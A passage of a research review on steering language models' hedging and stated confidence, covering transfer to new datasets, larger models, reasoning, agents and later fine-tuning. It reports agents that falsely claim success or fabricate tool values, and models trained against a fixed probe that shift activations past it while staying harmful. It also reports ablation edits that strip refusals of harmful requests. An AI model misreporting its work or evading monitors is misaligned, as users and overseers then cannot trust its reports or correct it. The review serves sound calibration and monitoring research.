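A steering correction has two parts, and either could fail on new material. The direction changes the wording or the stated confidence number, and an estimate of uncertainty determines how strongly to steer. Ji and colleagues and Miao and Ungar tested their corrections on short questions with checkable answers, in models from 2024 or earlier. People also use language models to write long documents, reason through problems and carry out tasks as agents.

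### New questions

The hedging direction carries over well between sets of factual questions. Ji and colleagues steered with a VUF drawn from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA together in their main experiments, then tried one from TriviaQA alone in Llama 3.1 8B. On NQ-Open, confident false answers fell from 40.2 to 26.2 percent, the same drop as with the combined direction. On PopQA, they fell from 33.7 to 22.4 percent, compared with 21.6 percent for the combined direction. With about 1,000 test questions, that 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. Both results are much better than those with random vectors.

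This test provides little evidence about the dose, because the researchers calculated it from answers they sampled for the NQ-Open and PopQA questions. Sampling needs no training, so it works on any new set of short questions, although semantic entropy detected false answers less well on NQ-Open than on TriviaQA. The detector used to choose which answers to steer, however, needs training. A detector trained on TriviaQA, where doubtful wording tends to accompany false answers, could misjudge answers on PopQA, where such wording usually means a refusal.

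Miao and Ungar built a vector for stated confidence from MATH and applied it to three other datasets. The table shows how many percentage points average confidence rose when steering strength went from −0.75 to 0.75. For comparison, it includes results for vectors that they appear to have built from each dataset.

| Model and source of the vector | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
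| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 72.6 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same dataset | 69.4 | 69.9 | 47.2 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 78.3 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Mistral 7B, same dataset | 72.1 | 60.0 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 10.5 | 11.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, same dataset | 14.8 | 22.3 | 11.5 |

In Llama and Mistral, the MATH vector worked at least as well as the others. In Qwen, it had little effect on other datasets, but the vectors built from those datasets also had little effect, so poor transfer is only part of the reason. Qwen's confidence moved by 63.2 points on MATH and seems much harder to shift on other questions.

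These comparisons are rough because the two experiments gave different results even without steering. Llama's average unsteered confidence on MMLU was 48.5 percent in one and 18.7 percent in the other, so the experiments must have differed in something besides the vector.

The steering strength carries over less well than the direction. At a strength of −0.50, the MATH vector lowers Qwen's average confidence to 35.7 percent on MATH but leaves it at 59.1 percent on MMLU. A developer who used the MATH curve to choose strengths for MMLU would therefore get ratings about 23 points too high on questions with a target of 36 percent. A new dataset needs its own curve, and perhaps its own accuracy probe. Miao and Ungar's main calibration results are all for MATH, so they don't show how well the whole method works on other datasets.

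Zhao and colleagues steered ten components instead of a direction in the residual stream, and found that the best steering strength varied less. It was around 0.5 to 0.6 in four of their six combinations of model and dataset. The benefit still depended on the kind of question and was much smaller on MMLU than on PopQA.

### Other model families and larger models

A steering vector from one model family is generally useless in another. The residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B have different widths, so a vector from one doesn't fit the other. Mistral 7B has the same width as Llama, but the two models learned their internal coordinates separately, so the same direction need not mean the same thing in both. Only the procedure for finding a direction can carry over. Ji and colleagues' procedure worked in all three families, with a different cap on steering strength for each model.

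In the one larger model tested, Llama 3.1 70B, steering reduced confident false answers by 21 percent on average, compared with 31 percent in the 8B model. The results differ considerably between datasets.

| Relative fall in confident false answers | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 35% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 10% | 32% |

Most of the difference in improvement between the two models comes from NQ-Open. The larger model may have improved less because its wording already followed its semantic entropy more closely, which left less to correct. But its wording had the largest advantage on PopQA, where the two models improved by similar amounts. Because the comparison includes only one large model, a poorly chosen cap could also explain the result.

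The 70B model also lacks a comparison with random vectors. In the 8B model, random vectors lowered the rate of confident false answers by 4.4 points on average. If they did the same in the larger model, only about 2 points of its 6.3-point reduction would come from the VUF. The method may also help less as models grow, because MUC doesn't change errors that every sample repeats, and Tan and colleagues found that these make up a larger share of all errors in larger models.

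Kumaran's steering experiments used a much newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The vectors came from activations just after the model's answer, but they also worked when applied at the end of a later prompt, where they affected whether the model gave that answer or abstained. So directions related to confidence affect newer models too. But Kumaran measured whether the model abstained, so the experiment doesn't show that steering would improve its hedges or its stated confidence.

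Outside researchers can't run these tests on commercial models they can reach only through a company's servers, because steering requires access to the activations, which only the models' developers have.

### Uneven effects and damage to other abilities

Average results can hide large differences between questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests several reasons why steering may fail on some inputs:

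- The strength needed may vary from one input to the next. A weak push leaves the behaviour unchanged, while a strong one moves the activations outside their usual range.
- The vector may also contain other features, which then change as well.
- A direction learned from some topics or styles may not suit others.

The abrupt change from hedging to refusal in the Manhattan example fits the first of these. The gap that sets MUC's strength doesn't measure how close a particular answer is to becoming a refusal.

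Bhattarai and Alhanai offer two checks to make before steering. One is the signal-to-noise ratio described earlier. The other, mean alignment, applies when the examples come in contrasting pairs, and is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 4) and (4, 3). The steering vector is their mean, (3.5, 3.5), and each difference has a cosine of 0.99 with it. Two pairs with the differences (5, 0) and (0, 5) have a mean in the same direction, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.71 with it, so the steering vector describes these pairs much less well.

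Across six models, mean alignment correlated with the effect of steering at 0.63 to 0.82, and the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with it at 0.69 to 0.82. The signal-to-noise ratio still correlated at 0.74 after the researchers controlled for differences between datasets. Mean alignment would suit Miao and Ungar's vectors, because they compared prompts within each question. Only the signal-to-noise ratio is available for Ji and colleagues' vectors, because they used unpaired questions.

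Neither check measures damage to other abilities. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that steering can make a model less fluent on unrelated tasks, but they used multiple-choice questions and did not test this. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied logical reasoning and found that steering on every question at a strength of 1.5 or more made performance collapse on entailment questions, which ask whether one statement follows from another. Steering only on contradiction questions, the intended target, had no side effects on the original benchmark. But this required knowing each question's type in advance, which a deployed system would have to determine.

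Miao and Ungar's method and Zhao and colleagues' method avoid this risk because they change only the confidence rating. MUC could do more damage because it steers the answer itself, though only when the detector flags it.

Few right answers to factual questions were lost with MUC, but it could do worse on other requests. If a user asks for a poem, ten samples will be ten different poems with no hedges. Semantic entropy will be near its maximum and verbal uncertainty near zero, so the formula will give the strongest steering allowed. But the poems differ because the request leaves room for creativity, and a hedge would make no sense. A deployed version would first have to recognise which requests have a single right answer.

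### Long answers and reasoning

Ji and colleagues tested answers about a sentence long and list longer answers as future work. Semantic entropy becomes less useful as answers get longer. If an answer contains ten independent claims and two samples agree on each claim 90 percent of the time, they agree on all ten only about 35 percent of the time. The entropy will be high even though the model is fairly sure of each claim.

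The steering strength poses a similar problem, because MUC calculates one value for the whole answer. If a biography contains eight facts that the model knows and two that it has guessed, only the two guesses need hedges. A suitable method would have to measure uncertainty for each claim, as Yona and colleagues do when they score faithfulness, and adjust the strength as the model writes. Miao and Ungar's probe is hard to apply to long open-ended answers for a different reason. It learns to predict how often the model is right, and such answers are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong.

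In a long conversation, earlier hedges would remain in the model's context and might make later answers more hesitant even without steering. A steering strength chosen using single questions could therefore be too high.

Reasoning makes it harder to use a probe to decide how strongly to steer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on activations from before the model began to write, including in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. At high effort, a linear probe predicted whether the majority of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 from the same activations, so they still contained some information that a linear probe can't extract.

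A more complex probe may not solve the problem for Miao and Ungar, though. Their method needs to predict the share of answers that will be right, and on that task the neural network lost more accuracy at high effort than the linear probe did. Some loss is expected because these probes read the model's activations before it reasons, and the reasoning can determine whether it succeeds.

Althoubi found that reasoning models' wrong answers agree with each other more often, which makes sampling harder to use with them. Where to steer is also unclear. If MUC steered every token of the written reasoning, it might change how the model solves the problem as well as how it words the answer. Steering only the final answer would avoid this, but the model's level of certainty may already be set by then.

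### Agents that report success

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or filling in forms. When it finishes, it usually reports whether it succeeded. A false report of success resembles a confident hallucination but may be harder for the user to check.

False reports of success are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where software checks the final result. Among agents designed to signal when they have finished, 75.8 percent of failures came with a claim of success. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models after an action had visibly failed, and 22.8 percent of their responses still claimed success.

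The activations contain some information about whether a task will succeed. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters on shell commands, database queries and Python programs. One of their probes averages the last layer's activations at the end of each action and predicts success from that average. Its AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for calibrated token probabilities. This probe or another activation-based method scored best in all nine combinations of model and task.

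The probability baseline often had the lower ECE, for the same reason that constant confidence looked good earlier. With DeepSeek's model on shell commands, the baseline's ECE was only 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.48, so it did no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

These probes may mostly detect difficult tasks rather than failures in particular runs. Mammen and colleagues ran each task once per model, so a probe could score well just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a better test, which compares different runs of the same task and checks the probe against a baseline that uses only the length of each run. Mammen and colleagues also compare their probes mainly with token probabilities, rather than with what the agent says about its own success.

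*Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing a probe with an agent's own judgement. It studies decision models, which choose an agent's next step from a fixed list that includes stopping because the task is done. A decision model reads both the current state of the environment and a record of what the agent has done. The paper tests these models on constructed cases in which a step had failed but was recorded as a success. Across four models and three kinds of task, the models went ahead as if the step had worked in 53 to 100 percent of these cases.

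The table shows how well three of the models could distinguish failed steps from successful ones when both were recorded as successful. Each model's own score is the probability it gives to going ahead.

| AUROC for whether the step worked | Model's own score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Simulated household tasks | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 |
| Simulated online shopping | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 |

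The perfect scores in the household and shopping tasks are less impressive because a classifier that reads only the text also scored 1.00. A failed step in these tasks leaves an obvious trace in the text, such as "Nothing happens". The phone results are better evidence, because the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80 on the full set of phone cases, while the text classifier scored only 0.59. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found a similar gap on planning problems, where a probe correctly judged 66 percent of proposed answers and the models' own judgements were right 50 percent of the time.

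Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tried steering. On a set of artificial cases in which the record wrongly claimed success, steering raised a decision model's accuracy from 0.48 to at most 0.70, while reading the probe directly gave 0.89. Their patching experiments suggest that the probe does better because it can read the evidence in the middle layers, before the record outweighs it. In a model with 32 layers, most of the phone screen's effect on the decision was present by layer 24, but only a quarter of the effect of the claimed success was.

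The researchers therefore used the probe to block actions instead of steering the model. In the shopping task, they made 30 percent of the agent's actions fail silently and measured how many purchases met the user's request.

| Method | Successful tasks |
|---|---|
| No probe | 8.5% |
| Probe trained on constructed examples | 2.5% |
| Probe trained on the agent's own earlier runs | 13.5% |

The probe trained on constructed examples blocked 95 percent of purchases, even though the examples came from the same shopping site. A few hundred examples from the agent itself fixed the problem. Fine-tuning also helped only on tasks similar to those used in training. After training on phone tasks, a model wrongly stopped after 47 percent of failed steps in new apps, down from 91 percent, but it did no better on the household or shopping tasks.

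There seems to be no published attempt to steer an agent's stated confidence to match a probe's prediction of task success. The closest test, *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026), concerns honesty. Steering one model reduced false reports in the kind of episode that the direction came from, but not in other kinds.

Any such method would have to compete with the much simpler remedy of telling an agent how to report a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studied agents whose tools had failed to return a value. Depending on the prompt, the agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. Adding a one-sentence instruction on reporting failures cut the rate about tenfold, and the same sentence worked in three other agent set-ups. Most of the fabrication occurred when the agent's input contained no sign that the tool had failed.

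### After further training

Developers often train a model further after its release, and a direction found in the old version might not work in the new one. Miao and Ungar tested a similar case by applying confidence vectors from base models to the instruction-tuned versions. The table gives the average stated confidence.

| Strength | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct |
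|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 11.4 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| −0.50 | 39.2 | 46.7 | 75.5 |
| −0.25 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| 0 | 87.8 | 63.2 | 88.4 |
| 0.25 | 92.3 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| 0.50 | 94.4 | 86.6 | 94.1 |
| 0.75 | 95.8 | 90.2 | 98.6 |

The vectors still moved confidence the right way in all three models, so instruction tuning had not erased the direction. But the effect of a given strength had changed. In Llama, a strength of −0.25 lowered confidence by only 2 points, and −0.50 lowered it by almost 49. Reusing the base model's curve of confidence against strength could make the ratings worse. On MATH, the base model needed a strength of about +0.33 to reach 60 percent confidence. In the instruction-tuned model, that strength would give about 93 percent, and reaching 60 percent would take about −0.39. The two curves may come from different questions, but a developer would clearly have to measure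 the curve again after instruction tuning.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that other vectors can also keep working after a model is trained further. In most cases, vectors trained to improve a model's mathematics kept some of their benefit when moved between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of the same model.

A harder test is to build steering into a model and then train it further. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They edited each matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream:

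*W* ← *W* − *a* *r**r*ᵀ*W*.

With *a* = 1, the matrix's output no longer has any component along the direction *r*, which makes the ablation described earlier permanent. A smaller *a* weakens the direction, and a plus sign strengthens it. The researchers used the method to reduce refusals and, separately, to make answers shorter.

They then gave the models ordinary training, either supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly.

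| Average over five models | Original | Steered | After fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answer, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The share of steering's effect that survived is the effect left after training divided by the original effect. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering cut refusals from 97 to 8 percent, and fine-tuning brought them back to 63 percent, so (97 − 63)/(97 − 8), or 38 percent, of the effect survived. On average, 31 percent of the effect on refusal survived fine-tuning and 98 percent survived RLHF. For the effect on length, the averages were 73 percent after fine-tuning and 103 percent after RLHF. Models differed widely, and one lost both effects completely after fine-tuning.

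Glass and colleagues attribute the losses to the content of the training data. About 0.1 percent of the fine-tuning examples were refusals, which worked directly against the edit, while few examples worked against short answers. The fine-tuning and RLHF experiments used different data, so they don't show that RLHF weakens edits less than fine-tuning does.

Training reversed less than 1 percent of the edit, even in models that had gone back to refusing, so the models must have recovered the behaviour in another way. Steering may therefore no longer have its effect even if the old direction is intact after training. Glass and colleagues suspect that steering along the same direction again would not work, but they did not test this.

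No one seems to have run such a test on a hedging or confidence direction. Further training could weaken a hedging edit if the data consist mostly of answers without hedges, which would work against it much as examples of refusal worked against the refusal edit. A developer can't store MUC in the weights this way anyway, because its strength changes with each question. Glass and colleagues recommend steering while the model runs where possible, since a developer can extract a new vector after each round of training. For MUC, the developer would have to sample and score answers to thousands of questions again, and probably choose a new cap and refit the detector.

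A probe can also stop working, especially if developers train a model to satisfy it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower a probe's score for harmful answers. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations moved to the safe side of its boundary, but their answers remained harmful. Updating the probe throughout training made the answers much less harmful, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmfulness. If the same holds for uncertainty, a developer who trains a model against a fixed probe would have to replace that probe before using it to decide how strongly to steer.
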